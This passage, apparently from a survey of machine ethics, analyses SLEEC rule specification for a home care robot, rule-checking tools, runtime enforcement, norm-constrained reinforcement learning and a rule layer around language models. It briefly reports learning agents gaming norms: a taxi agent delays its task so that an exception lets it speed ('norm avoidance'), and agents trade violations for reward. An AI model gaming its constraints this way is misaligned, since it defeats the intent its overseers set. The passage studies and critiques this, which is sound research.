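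This is a fair description of the work, since in every case above a person had already noticed what mattered and typed it in. Singh discusses a drone that must decide whether to bomb a weapons factory beside a hospital. Before any proof could begin, something would have to turn the scene into a maxim that mentions the hospital. Singh lists this translation as an open problem that machine learning might help to solve. But the objection is to using the logic alone, not to the logic itself, and the gap may be narrowing. Lazar believes, partly because of his own tests, that language models now have the perception that earlier systems lacked.

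A language model could therefore write the maxim and the background facts, and a prover could derive what follows from them. Lazar might question the need for a prover if the model can already judge the case. One answer is that people can inspect a derivation line by line, and so can see that Karli's false promise fails before anyone universalises it. But the prover would not detect the error if the model described a murder as destroying a collection of cells.

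## A care robot governed by rules agreed with stakeholders

Some researchers base a machine's rules on what its stakeholders agree, rather than on a philosopher's moral principle as the Kantian programs did. The stakeholders, such as users, developers and regulators, work with lawyers and ethicists to agree on how the machine should behave in the situations it is likely to meet. Engineers then write the agreement as SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Each rule has the form "when this happens, do that, unless an exception applies". Beverley Townsend and colleagues proposed a method for drawing up such rules in 2022, and several groups have since built tools to check and enforce them.

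In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) divide norm operationalisation into five stages. Developers specify what the agent can do, elicit rules from stakeholders, check the rules for faults, build the agent, and verify that it complies with them. The running example is ALMI, a project that developed a mobile robot to help a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home.

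### From autonomy to assent

Potential users and their carers at a Barcelona Alzheimer's centre helped choose ALMI's two tasks. The robot helps its user cook a simple pasta dish, and it calls emergency support after a fall or a fire. In the first stage, the developers list the capabilities these tasks need. Some are events, such as the smoke alarm going off or the robot calling for help. Others are measures, which are values the robot can look up, such as whether the user is busy. The list and the relevant norms affect each other. A camera that can detect a fall raises questions about privacy, and a robot that can tell when someone is unwell should also have a way to get help.

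In the second stage, stakeholders take general principles from sources such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the EU AI Act and professional codes. A robot cannot measure autonomy, so the stakeholders choose a proxy for it, which here is the user's assent. They match the proxy to a capability, in this case a measure called humanAssents that relies on voice recognition. Then they ask which of the robot's actions should depend on it. Calinescu and colleagues give three sample rules:

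- R1: at mealtime, inform the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is occupied, in which case remind them later.
- R2: when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- R3: when a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless they do not assent, in which case do not call within 4 minutes.

The rule language itself is nearly as readable. In it, R2 is "when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes".

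Assent is a rough proxy for autonomy, especially with these users. Someone who has just hit their head may refuse help out of confusion. Timing is also a problem. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, define a measure as a query whose answer is always immediately available, and a rule reads its measures as soon as its trigger occurs. But the robot can ask a fallen person for assent only after the fall. If humanAssents is false until the user says yes, R3 bans the call for four minutes even if the user asks for help after ten seconds. Developers could avoid this by having the robot ask before registering the fall as an event, or by relying on consent the user gave in advance.

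### What "unless" means

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate the rules into ordinary propositional logic. They point out that "unless" implies less than people tend to assume. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" implies that she attends if she is not in Rome. It does not strictly imply that she stays away if she is in Rome, because one can add without contradiction that she may then join remotely. SLEEC rules remove the doubt by adding "in which case", so that "φ unless ψ, in which case χ" means (¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ).

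Their example is a nursing-home robot. When the user asks it to open the curtains, it should open them, unless the user is undressed, in which case it should refuse and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them after all. Let *a* stand for "the user asks", *d* for "dressed" and *h* for "highly distressed". Let *o* stand for an obligation to open the curtains, *n* for an obligation not to, and *s* for an obligation to explain. The rule becomes:

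(*a* ∧ *d* → *o*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*h* → *n* ∧ *s*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ *h* → *o*)

In this translation, distress matters only if the user is also undressed. Getir Yaman and colleagues instead let the last exception whose condition is true decide the outcome, regardless of the earlier ones. One of their rules requires a firefighting drone to sound an alarm when its camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must fly home, unless the temperature is above 35 degrees, in which case it need do nothing. If it is 40 degrees and nobody is nearby, the drone need do nothing under their reading, but must sound the alarm under the nested reading. The two readings agree about the curtains, because a dressed and distressed user gets them opened either way.

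Missing time limits cause similar trouble. R1 sets no limit for "remind them later". Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, read a missing limit as "immediately", whereas Getir Yaman and colleagues allow any amount of time to pass. On either reading, the robot only has to postpone the message, and none of the three rules requires the robot ever to deliver it.

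The language also has an "otherwise" clause for missed deadlines. For example, a rule may require the drone to sound its alarm within two seconds, "otherwise" fly home. The clause resembles a contrary-to-duty obligation, except that Feng and colleagues count the rule as fulfilled if the agent misses the deadline and then carries out the fallback. A drone with a working loudspeaker could therefore wait two seconds, fly home and comply fully. In the cottage regulations discussed earlier, this would amount to treating a white fence as permitted.

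### A fall and a fire

R2 and R3 can conflict if a user falls and refuses help while the house is on fire. If the fall happens at minute 0, R3 bans the call until minute 4. When the smoke alarm sounds, R2 requires a call within two minutes. The robot cannot satisfy both rules if the alarm sounds between minute 0 and minute 2, because the ban covers those two minutes entirely. If the alarm sounds at minute 3, the robot can wait until the ban ends and call before minute 5.

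Calinescu and colleagues print a ban of four minutes in R3 but speak of three minutes when they discuss the conflict. With a three-minute ban, the rules conflict only if the alarm sounds between minute 0 and minute 1. Their commentary describes a conflict whenever the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall, which is too broad for either figure. If it sounds at minute 2.5, the robot has until minute 4.5 to call, and both bans end before then. (The endpoints depend on whether a ban includes its final instant. Feng and colleagues include it, and so do these calculations.)

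The proposed repair cuts the ban to one minute. This works for every alarm that sounds after the fall, because the deadline is then at least two minutes after it. The repair can fail if the alarm sounds before the fall. Suppose the alarm sounds 90 seconds before the fall and the robot, which has two minutes to call, has not yet done so. When the user falls, the robot has 30 seconds left, but the user's refusal bans the call for a full minute. The robot must then break a rule, even though it has broken none so far.

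| Length of ban | Alarm after the fall: conflict if it sounds | Alarm before the fall, no call made yet: conflict if it sounded |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes (R3 as printed) | up to 2 minutes after | up to 2 minutes before |
| 3 minutes (commentary) | up to 1 minute after | up to 2 minutes before |
| 1 minute (repair) | never | 1 to 2 minutes before |

A robot that always called as soon as the alarm sounded would avoid the conflicts in the last column, but R2 does not require this. A better repair would add an exception to R3 for a smoke alarm that is already sounding. This would remove the conflict with the one-minute ban but not with the four-minute ban, because R3's exceptions apply only if they hold at the moment of the fall, and an alarm could start a minute later.

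The shorter ban also has a moral drawback. The stakeholders chose assent to protect autonomy, and the revision leaves only a quarter of the original protection. The clash it resolves arises only in a fire, but the revised rule applies to every fall, and in the great majority of falls nothing is burning. After one minute the rule neither requires nor forbids a call, so a robot could overrule a clear-headed refusal after 61 seconds and still comply.

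### Two ways of checking the rules

The third stage uses two kinds of tool to look for such faults. Getir Yaman and colleagues translate each rule into tock-CSP, a notation for processes that react to events over time. An event called "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. The process for R2 waits for the smoke alarm, allows at most two minutes of tocks before the call must happen, then returns to waiting. A model checker called FDR runs such processes side by side. It reports a conflict if two rules cannot both always be obeyed, and a redundancy if obeying one rule always means obeying the other. According to Calinescu and colleagues, this method reveals the conflict between R2 and R3. Because the method compares rules in pairs, it can miss a fault that appears only when three rules are combined.

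Feng and colleagues examine the whole rule set at once, with a tool called LEGOS-SLEEC. It works with traces, which are possible histories made up of events, measures and times. Let L(R) be the set of all traces that obey every rule in R. The tool looks for four kinds of fault:

- A rule is redundant if removing it adds no traces to L(R).
- R is insufficient if L(R) contains a trace with some behaviour that stakeholders have listed as a concern.
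- R is over-restrictive if L(R) contains no trace that achieves a purpose stakeholders have listed.
- A rule conflicts with others in a situation if the history up to its trigger has broken no rule but every continuation breaks one. The alarm 90 seconds before the fall creates such a situation.

If one rule requires the robot to call support within 10 minutes of a fall, and another requires it to leave the user within 15 minutes of calling, the robot must leave within 25 minutes of the fall. These rules are over-restrictive if the robot's purpose includes staying with a fallen person for at least 30 minutes. The tool turns each question about the rules into a logical formula and checks whether any sequence of events could satisfy it. If so, the tool displays that sequence, called a trace. Otherwise, it highlights the words in the rules that make the formula impossible to satisfy, so that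 a lawyer or an ethicist can find the problem without reading a proof.

For ALMI, this method reveals a worse fault in R3 than the clash with the smoke alarm. An unconscious person cannot assent, so R3 bans the call when help is most urgent. After the four minutes, the rules would allow the robot to call but not require it to. Calinescu and colleagues repair the rule by applying the ban only if the user is responsive and does not assent. The robot then needs a new way to check whether the user is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

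Feng and colleagues applied the tool to 233 rules from nine projects, including ALMI, a robot that helps people dress, a hospital triage system and a drone that treats diseased trees. The tool took less than a minute per project on a laptop. It found 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 of insufficiency. It also reported another 6 cases of insufficiency that the stakeholders dismissed as spurious. ALMI's full set of 39 rules had 3 conflicts and one genuine gap. The stakeholders had already reviewed all the rules by hand and missed these faults. The conflicts were particularly hard to spot because each depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 measures involved.

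Most repairs (60%) added a rule, and 23% refined an existing one. This suggests that people find it easier to write exceptions to a bad rule than to notice that a rule is missing. The rules may still have problems when the tool reports none, because it does not look for every type of situational conflict and cannot test for a concern that nobody has listed.

### Building and verifying the robot

In the fourth stage, developers train the robot on examples marked as obeying or breaking the rules. They also add guardrails, separate pieces of software that block forbidden actions while the robot runs. Calinescu and colleagues describe a guardrail for falls that blocks the emergency call unless the user assents or a more urgent trigger, such as the smoke alarm, applies. Unlike the repaired rule, this guardrail does not depend on whether the user is responsive, so taken literally it would again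 leave an unconscious person without help. It also gives the smoke alarm a priority that appears nowhere in the written rules. The priority is sensible, but it should be in the rules, where the checkers can examine it.

The fifth stage checks a design against the rules. Engineers draw the control software as a diagram in a language called RoboChart, a tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP, and a model checker looks for violations. Calinescu and colleagues imagine a design in which the robot finishes its current task before it responds to an emergency. The checker returns a trace in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and five minutes pass between the fall and the call, but R3 allows only four. The engineers would have to change the design. Once a diagram passes, other tools can generate the robot's code from it, which reduces the risk that the program will differ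 from the verified design.

### Enforcing the rules while a robot runs

Verification before deployment is of little use if the rules change afterwards or if nobody can model the robot's software. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, instead attach an enforcer to a finished robot. Their system, SLEEC@run.time, works in a loop. A monitor turns sensor readings into the conditions used in the rules (a room at 26 degrees or above counts as "too warm", for example). An executable model of the rules determines which obligations apply. An executor then translates these into tasks, which override the robot's planned tasks. Developers can upload new rules without changing the robot's other software.

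Nine rules govern a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre, where it helps patients with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet. If a patient asks for food between meals, the robot explains why they cannot eat yet. If the patient's glucose is low, it instead brings an approved snack and informs the nurse. Another rule lets the robot share medical data on request if the patient has consented and the person asking is authorised.

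To test the enforcer, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 random combinations of conditions. The enforcer produced the expected obligations every time. It took 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most, of which only about 2 milliseconds were spent on the rules. In further tests with artificial rule sets, the time spent on the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it often stayed below 300 milliseconds with about 300 clauses, far more than the nine rules contain. The conditions were simulated, and a small wheeled robot replaced the humanoid. The team also demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid, but that prototype cannot yet handle time limits, so it could not enforce ALMI's R2, which consists mainly of a deadline.

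The perfect score shows that the software follows the rules as written, because the expected answers came from the same rules. Some of the rules are faulty. Under one of them, the robot should ask permission to leave the door open when a patient wants privacy but the room is too warm. As printed, the rule's last exception requires the robot to do nothing if it has not asked for permission, so it could never ask for the first time. The "not" is presumably a mistake, since two companion rules deal with the patient's answer.

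A more serious problem comes from the nested reading of "unless", which De Sanctis and colleagues use. If a patient is not ready to eat at mealtime, the robot reminds them to eat. The rule has exceptions for a patient who is asleep, then for one in REM sleep, and finally for one at risk of hypoglycaemia, in which case the robot alerts the nurse. Under the nested reading, the final exception applies only if the earlier ones do. The robot therefore reminds an awake patient at risk of hypoglycaemia to eat, but does not alert the nurse. Under Getir Yaman and colleagues' reading, it would alert the nurse at once. De Sanctis and colleagues defend a similar ordering in their exercise rule, where the robot encourages a struggling patient before it considers physical problems. They say that severe problems belong in the robot's ordinary programming, outside the ethical rules. That may be reasonable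 for exercise, but it is hard to see why the hypoglycaemia exception should not cover patients who are awake.

All these systems treat conditions such as "undressed" and "distressed" as either true or false. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. In their version of the curtain rule, each type of clothing gets a score, say 0.4 for a top and 0.5 for trousers, and the user counts as dressed if the scores add up to at least 0.8. The robot estimates distress from age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. In their worked example, the estimate is 0.635, which exceeds a threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains although the user is undressed. The method has the advantage of letting users set their own standard of dress. But the robot must still either act or not act, so someone still has to make the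 difficult judgement when choosing the threshold. A fever or a brisk walk could also raise the same vital signs as distress.

### What agreement secures

The smart home that would not evacuate showed how people can approve sensible-looking entries without seeing their consequences. SLEEC tools partly solve this problem by showing stakeholders a sequence of events that the rules allow or make impossible. Almost anyone shown a robot leaving an unconscious person on the floor can see what is wrong. The stakeholders in Feng and colleagues' study found these sequences helpful and wanted to use the tool while still writing the rules.

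Those stakeholders were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers, all co-authors of the paper. Feng and colleagues sensibly kept them separate from the tool's developers, but nobody took part as a user of one of the machines. De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed a convenience sample of four academics who had published on SLEEC rules. No patient or nurse commented on when the robot should wake someone for lunch. ALMI's developers did better by involving potential users and carers, who helped to choose the tasks, but it is less clear how much say they had over the rules.

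Experts do not always agree either. In the interviews, one expert argued that withholding medical data when there is no consent is a legal requirement and does not serve autonomy, while two others thought that it does. De Sanctis and colleagues adopted the single expert's view. The robot would behave the same way under either view, but the interviews gave no procedure for settling a dispute that did affect its behaviour. Feng and colleagues' stakeholders had a dispute that might, over whether it is bad for patients to be able to disconnect the sensors that track their health. A checker can show that the rules allow this, but people have to decide whether they should.

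Consistency is a weak test of a set of rules. A set containing only a rule that forbade the robot to call for help would pass the checks for conflict and redundancy. It would fail the check for insufficiency only if somebody had listed an unanswered fall as a concern. De Sanctis and colleagues likewise define an ethically acceptable state as one in which no rule is triggered, assuming that the rules are complete. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to tell when a set of rules is sufficient, and quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. They call for better methods of deliberation and formal criteria for deciding when to stop adding rules.

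Agreeing rules with stakeholders can produce a record of who accepted which rule and why, so that others can challenge it. This is valuable for a machine that enters people's homes. It gives less assurance to a user who was not consulted and whose values differ from those of the people who were. Calinescu and colleagues list adaptation to individual users as an open problem, and De Sanctis and colleagues suggest that a robot might one day negotiate its obligations with the user. Both ideas would make the rules harder to verify in advance.

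Calinescu and colleagues recommend cancelling the project if stakeholders cannot agree, or if the robot would need capabilities that nobody can build or afford. They regard this as a positive outcome, and it does prevent the deployment of a machine that would violate people's norms. But it also lets whoever is hardest to satisfy veto the project, and it can harm the people the robot was meant to serve. For example, a person who lives alone and falls would have no robot to call for help. Stakeholders considering cancellation should compare the robot with the help its users would otherwise get.

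## Learning agents constrained by norms

ALMI's rules govern a robot with software designed by engineers. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns its behaviour by trial and error. At each step it is in a state, such as a position in a maze, and takes an action. It then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state, which often depends partly on chance. A policy specifies an action for every state, and training aims for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight. A common method, Q-learning, estimates, for each action in each state, the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action and chooses the best actions afterwards. After every step, the program moves the estimate for the action just taken a little towards the reward received plus the highest estimate for any action in the new state.

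### Why a penalty is not an obligation

The simplest way to teach such an agent a norm is to take points off its reward for each violation, but the agent will then learn to violate the norm whenever it gains more than it loses. If a taxi loses 50 points for driving on the pavement and gains 100 by reaching a passenger that way, it will learn to drive on the pavement. A larger penalty helps only if the designers know the most the agent could gain from a violation. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, points out that no penalty is sure to be large enough when rewards have no upper limit. Cancelling the reward for a forbidden action does not work either. Cancelling a reward of −10 leaves the agent better off, and a second violation adds no further penalty.

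Designers also have to decide which actions in which states deserve the penalty, which is difficult when norms interact. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a car that must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. The designers have to specify that turning right counts as proceeding, and perhaps that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. Conflicts and contrary-to-duty obligations add to the difficulty. A driver rushing a dying child to hospital should not be penalised for speeding. In the cottage regulations, a flat penalty for putting up a fence gives an owner who has decided to have one anyway no reason to paint it white.

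*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) objects more broadly that a system built to optimise can never be governed by norms, and argues that deployers should manage it as an instrument instead of trusting its judgement. The paper may be right about what responding to a norm requires, but this does not count against checking such a system from outside, which is a way of managing an instrument.

### A supervisor that labels actions

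Neufeld and colleagues introduced a normative supervisor for this purpose in 2021. It is a separate program that judges the learning agent's actions using defeasible deontic logic, which has three kinds of rule:

- A strict rule holds without exception.
- A defeasible rule holds unless a stronger rule or a contrary fact overrides it.
- A defeater can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. Explicit permissions work this way.

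The logic also includes constitutive norms, which state that one thing counts as another. At each step, the supervisor translates the state into facts, adds the norms and a constraint that the agent can take only one action at a time, and passes everything to a theorem prover called SPINdle. Because of the constraint, an obligation to take one action forbids the others.

Neufeld's test case is the arcade game Pac-Man. The player normally gains points by eating ghosts while they are "scared", but here Pac-Man has a duty of benevolence. Suppose a scared blue ghost is in the cell to the east. The supervisor reasons as follows:

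1. A labelling function reports that the ghost is blue, scared and to the east.
2. Moving into a scared ghost's cell counts as eating it, so moving east counts as eating the blue ghost.
3. Eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person.
4. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent.
5. Pac-Man ought to be benevolent, so the prover concludes that moving east is forbidden.

The supervisor can use this conclusion in two ways. As a filter, it removes "east" from the actions Pac-Man may choose. If the norms forbid every action, another component finds the ones that violate the norms least. During training, the supervisor can instead let Pac-Man move east and record a penalty of −1. If the designers add a permission to eat blue ghosts, step 5 no longer follows and the move carries no penalty.

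The proof covers the label on each action. As with the cleaning robot's camera, it does not cover the facts that the labelling function supplies. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) uses the same logic to encode laws for a robot that plans with a model of its world. The robot's designers also choose whether obligations override the agent's intentions (a "social" agent) or intentions override obligations (a "deviant" agent).

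### Does the size of the penalty matter?

Neufeld keeps the penalties separate from the game score, so the agent learns two sets of estimates, one for points and one for violations. A policy counts as ethical if it has the best possible expected total of penalties. Neufeld proved that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies are ethical. For example, multiplying every penalty by 100 multiplies every policy's total by 100 and leaves their order unchanged. Neufeld used a penalty of −1 throughout the experiments.

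The agent still has to combine the two sets of estimates. One version adds them, giving the violations a weight. A penalty of 100 with a weight of 1 has the same effect as a penalty of 1 with a weight of 100, so the theorem only replaces the choice of a penalty with the choice of a weight. Neufeld relies on an earlier result that a sufficient weight exists, and on a known algorithm for finding it. The other version needs no weight because it ranks the objectives. It keeps only the actions with the best estimate for violations, then picks the one with the best estimate for points.

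"Ethical" means less here than it may seem to, because the total discounts later violations. If each step reduces their weight by a tenth, two violations ten steps away together count for 0.7 of a violation now. Alcaraz recommends not discounting violations when the task has a definite end.

The first experiment used a grid of five by three cells with one randomly moving ghost. Winning earned 500 points, losing cost 500, and eating the scared ghost earned 200. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games. The weighted and ranked versions learned the same policy, so they share a row here:

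| Agent | Filter during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Trained with penalties | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Ordinary learner | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Trained with penalties | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Training with penalties removed five-sixths of the violations, but the agent still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. The last row shows that a better policy existed, with almost no ghosts eaten and a higher score, so training had not reached the optimum that the theorem describes. The filter left far fewer violations but ruined the ordinary learner's play, because that agent had never learned to plan around forbidden moves. Neufeld compares the agent to a car that detects that a road is private only when it gets there and has to turn back. Using both methods together gave the best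 results.

A norm can also help an agent with its task. In *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), simulated rescuers that had to avoid hazardous cells never violated the norm. One of them completed 81.3% of its assigned tasks, compared with 72.6% for an agent that pursued only the task. But hazards also slowed the agents down, so the norm and the task mostly favoured the same actions in that simulation.

Neufeld's second experiment used a larger maze with a blue ghost and an orange ghost. There were too many states to estimate the value of each separately, so the agent estimated values from a few features, such as the number of ghosts nearby. The ordinary learner ate 1.67 ghosts per game, and the weighted version trained with penalties ate 0.034. Because its strict ranking put the prohibition above the whole task, the ranked version stayed in its starting position, where it could not violate anything.

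When Neufeld then permitted Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts, the weighted agent kept avoiding both colours. The supervisor labelled the actions correctly, but the agent's features did not distinguish blue from orange. With a separate feature for each colour, the agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and 0.020 orange ones. Correct labels therefore work only if the learner's features distinguish the cases that the norm treats differently.

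The method does not handle contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose an agent ought to do *a*, and ought to do *b* if it does not do *a*. The first obligation forbids every other action, so *b* and a third action *c* receive the same penalty. Neufeld suggests grading the penalties by how much of the normative system an action violates. This seems necessary, but it would make the size of the penalties matter again, since the theorem assumes a single penalty for all violations.

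This approach handles conflicts between norms better. An agent that obeys the stronger of two conflicting norms receives no penalty, which is right for the driver with the dying child but less clearly right when the agent's own earlier choices caused the conflict.

### Obligations with probabilities

Neufeld's prover judges single actions, whereas some norms concern a whole course of events whose outcome is uncertain. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, express these in a logic called Expected Act Utilitarianism. Its basic form is "the agent ought to see to it that φ". This is true if φ results from acting optimally, and an action is optimal if no other has a higher expected value. The requirement φ can include probabilities, for example:

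P≥0.85(¬hazard U goal)

In words, the probability that the agent reaches the goal without first entering a hazard is at least 0.85. Once a policy fixes the action in every state, only the outcomes of those actions are left to chance, and a model checker can calculate this probability by solving a set of equations.

The algorithm looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible while meeting the requirement:

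1. Start with a policy that meets the requirement.
2. For each state, calculate how likely each action is to lead to success from there, and discard actions below the threshold.
3. Switch to the remaining action with the highest value if this improves the policy.
4. Stop when a full pass through the states changes nothing.

Makarova and Abbas's theorem states that this process ends with a policy that meets the requirement and cannot be improved by changing the action in any single state. Such a policy may be far from the best. In one test, a robot in a world of six states had to reach a given state with a probability of at least 0.3. The algorithm stopped at a policy worth 26.03, while the best was worth 78.71. Random exploration can help the search get past such policies, though the theorem does not cover it. With the hazard requirement above, the most successful setting found the best policy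 in 42 of 100 runs.

The printed algorithm does not seem to guarantee even that the final policy meets the requirement, because the requirement concerns the starting state but step 2 applies the threshold to each state separately. Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and the agent's only action at the start leads to a crossroads with probability 0.9 and to a hazard otherwise. From the crossroads, a slow route always reaches the goal and a more rewarding route reaches it with probability 0.86. The slow route meets the requirement, with an overall probability of 0.9. The algorithm would still accept the more rewarding route because 0.86 exceeds 0.85, and the overall probability would fall to 0.774. Rechecking the starting state before each change would fix this. Makarova and Abbas did check the final policies in their experiments.

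Even with this repair, the guarantee would cover only expected behaviour, so a policy that enters a hazard on one run in ten would satisfy the requirement. Makarova and Abbas reply that engineers often derive such thresholds from the failure rates of components and a wider safety case. The calculation also needs the correct transition probabilities and a correct label on every hazard. Alcaraz objects that real environments have too many states for a program to store all the transitions. Makarova and Abbas do not yet deal with conflicting norms.

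The logic derives obligations from values, but here the engineers write the obligation directly and never specify the values from which it would follow. The method therefore does not calculate anyone's welfare, despite its name. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge the circularity, since constructing those values would require a criterion for good behaviour, and the formula already supplies one.

### From stakeholders' arguments to a trained taxi

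Alcaraz's thesis presents a pipeline called π-NoCCHIO, which lets stakeholders disagree about when a norm applies. Each stakeholder has an "avatar", a file that lists arguments and records which ones defeat which others. During training, the pipeline resolves conflicts between the avatars' arguments to decide which norms apply, and the agent receives −1 for breaking one that does.

Suppose an autonomous taxi has stopped on a city road beside an almost empty car park. One norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar argues that the vehicle is a taxi, which would create an exception, and the police's avatar replies that there is parking nearby. The program accepts any argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever that argument attacks, and repeats. It therefore accepts the parking argument, rejects the taxi exception and upholds the norm, so the taxi receives −1. It also upholds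 a second norm, against speeding, but the stationary taxi complies with that one.

After training, the taxi compares its estimates for violations and reward. In Alcaraz's example, a customer is waiting nearby:

| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 1 | 100 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 0 | 40 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 0 | 60 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 1 | 80 |

The taxi first discards the two actions that involve a violation, then chooses 50 km/h for its higher reward.

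In tests on a ten-by-ten grid, the agent trained for two million steps in about ten minutes. It scored 77 points out of 79 in one version of the task and the maximum of 140.5 in another, where it violated no norm. A variant that tolerated one expected violation took a short cut across the pavement for a higher reward, so the tolerance again lets the agent trade violations for reward, within a limit.

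Removing the avatars after training keeps the stakeholders' arguments private, but the deployed taxi then relies entirely on its learned estimates. Investigators can reconnect the avatars after an accident. The debate shows whether a violation occurred in a given state, if the program has recognised facts such as "parking nearby". It does not prove that the taxi will avoid violations, and Alcaraz lists formal guarantees as future work.

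Writing these arguments by hand is laborious, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that learns exceptions from examples. Its accuracy averaged 91.5% on six standard datasets, which cover subjects such as medical diagnoses and types of wine rather than moral choices. On recorded choices in self-driving-car dilemmas, it reached 98.4%. The resulting graph supports saving two people who crossed legally over five who crossed illegally. The graph reproduces the pattern in the recorded choices, but someone would still have to decide whether a car should follow that pattern.

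In the version where the taxi got a perfect score, it waited until evening, when an exception allowed it to drive fast, instead of collecting its passenger promptly. A record of zero violations would not reveal this behaviour, which Alcaraz calls "norm avoidance" and compares to adopting a dog during a lockdown to be allowed outside.

As a remedy, Alcaraz proposes tracking whether the agent caused the exception. The simplest version first minimises violations, then minimises the use of exceptions that the agent created, and only then maximises reward. A tram that dawdled at a stop so that it could speed later would do badly on the second criterion. More elaborate versions allow for an agent that had a legitimate reason to trigger the exception, such as picking up more passengers at a busy stop. The distinction is sensible, but it requires designers to list the agent's legitimate goals.

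### A moral layer around a language model

A language model's possible states cannot be listed in a table, but a separate program can still restrict what it does. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture with three parts. A moral module uses defeasible rules to determine which kinds of action are permissible. The language model chooses a specific action of one of those kinds, and a guard blocks the action if it is not of a permissible kind. A human adviser or committee corrects the rules when the system makes a mistake.

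Their example is a therapy assistant that starts with two rules: protect sensitive data and follow the patient's explicit wishes, with the second taking priority. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Their location is sensitive, so the moral module requires the assistant to protect it, and the assistant does nothing. The adviser adds a rule to report foreseeable harm, ranked above protecting data, only after the assistant has failed to help the patient.

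The patient then adds, "please do not intervene in my plan!" The rules about wishes and harm now conflict, and nobody has ranked them. The moral module therefore permits either reporting the danger or respecting the patient's wish, and leaves the choice to the language model. That choice may depend on how serious the risk is, but also on the model's own objective. The hardest moral decision thus falls to the component that the architecture was supposed to constrain. It would be safer to refer unranked conflicts to a person, or at least to have a cautious default.

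If the model decides to report the danger, the guard can check exactly whether, for instance, it is calling an emergency number. Checking whether a reply counts as "assessing the risk of self-harm" is harder, and Jahn and colleagues accept that the guard may sometimes give only probabilistic assurance. They describe proof-of-concept implementations but give no measurements of how well the architecture works.

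*Springdrift* (2026) describes a system for running language-model agents that includes a similar, still experimental component. The component sorts normative statements into 14 levels, from ethical down to aesthetic, and marks each statement as required, advisable or indifferent. Six fixed rules then settle conflicts. For example, a higher level overrides a lower one, and an ethical requirement is absolute. The same statements always produce the same verdict, but an ethical requirement misclassified as aesthetic would lose its priority.

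In both systems, the logic can apply only the norms whose conditions the agent has recognised. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) makes this explicit by letting norms depend on the agent's beliefs. The agent then chooses the decision with the lowest total weight of violations. If a therapy assistant misses a veiled threat of self-harm, the duty to report it never arises, and the assistant still complies fully with the norms that apply given its beliefs.

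Language models still appear to have difficulty recognising and following norms, even with a module added to help. *Reading the Room* (2026) tested frontier-level models with several designs of normative module on simple conventions, such as inserting a symbol, replacing one word with another or keeping to a set number of sentences. Performance was poor overall and varied greatly between types of norm. These conventions have no moral content, but a program can check exactly whether a model followed them, which is seldom possible for a duty to protect a patient.

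## How much computation moral theories demand

The aircraft chose among four landing sites, and Pac-Man never had more than a few moves. Programs can check every option in problems this small, but a hospital may face more combinations of treatments than any computer could check. Complexity theory studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. *On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) applied it to consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes, to deontology, which judges them by rules and duties, and to virtue ethics, which focuses on character.

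### Four patients and ten hours

Suppose a specialist has ten hours and four patients:

| Patient | Hours needed | Life-years gained |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 7 |
| D | 4 | 4 |

A quick rule is to take patients in order of life-years per hour, highest first, and skip anyone who no longer fits in the time left. It selects A and D, for 13 life-years, while the best choice, B and C, gives 14. With four patients there are only 16 possible selections, so the specialist could compare them all, but with 30 there are more than a billion.

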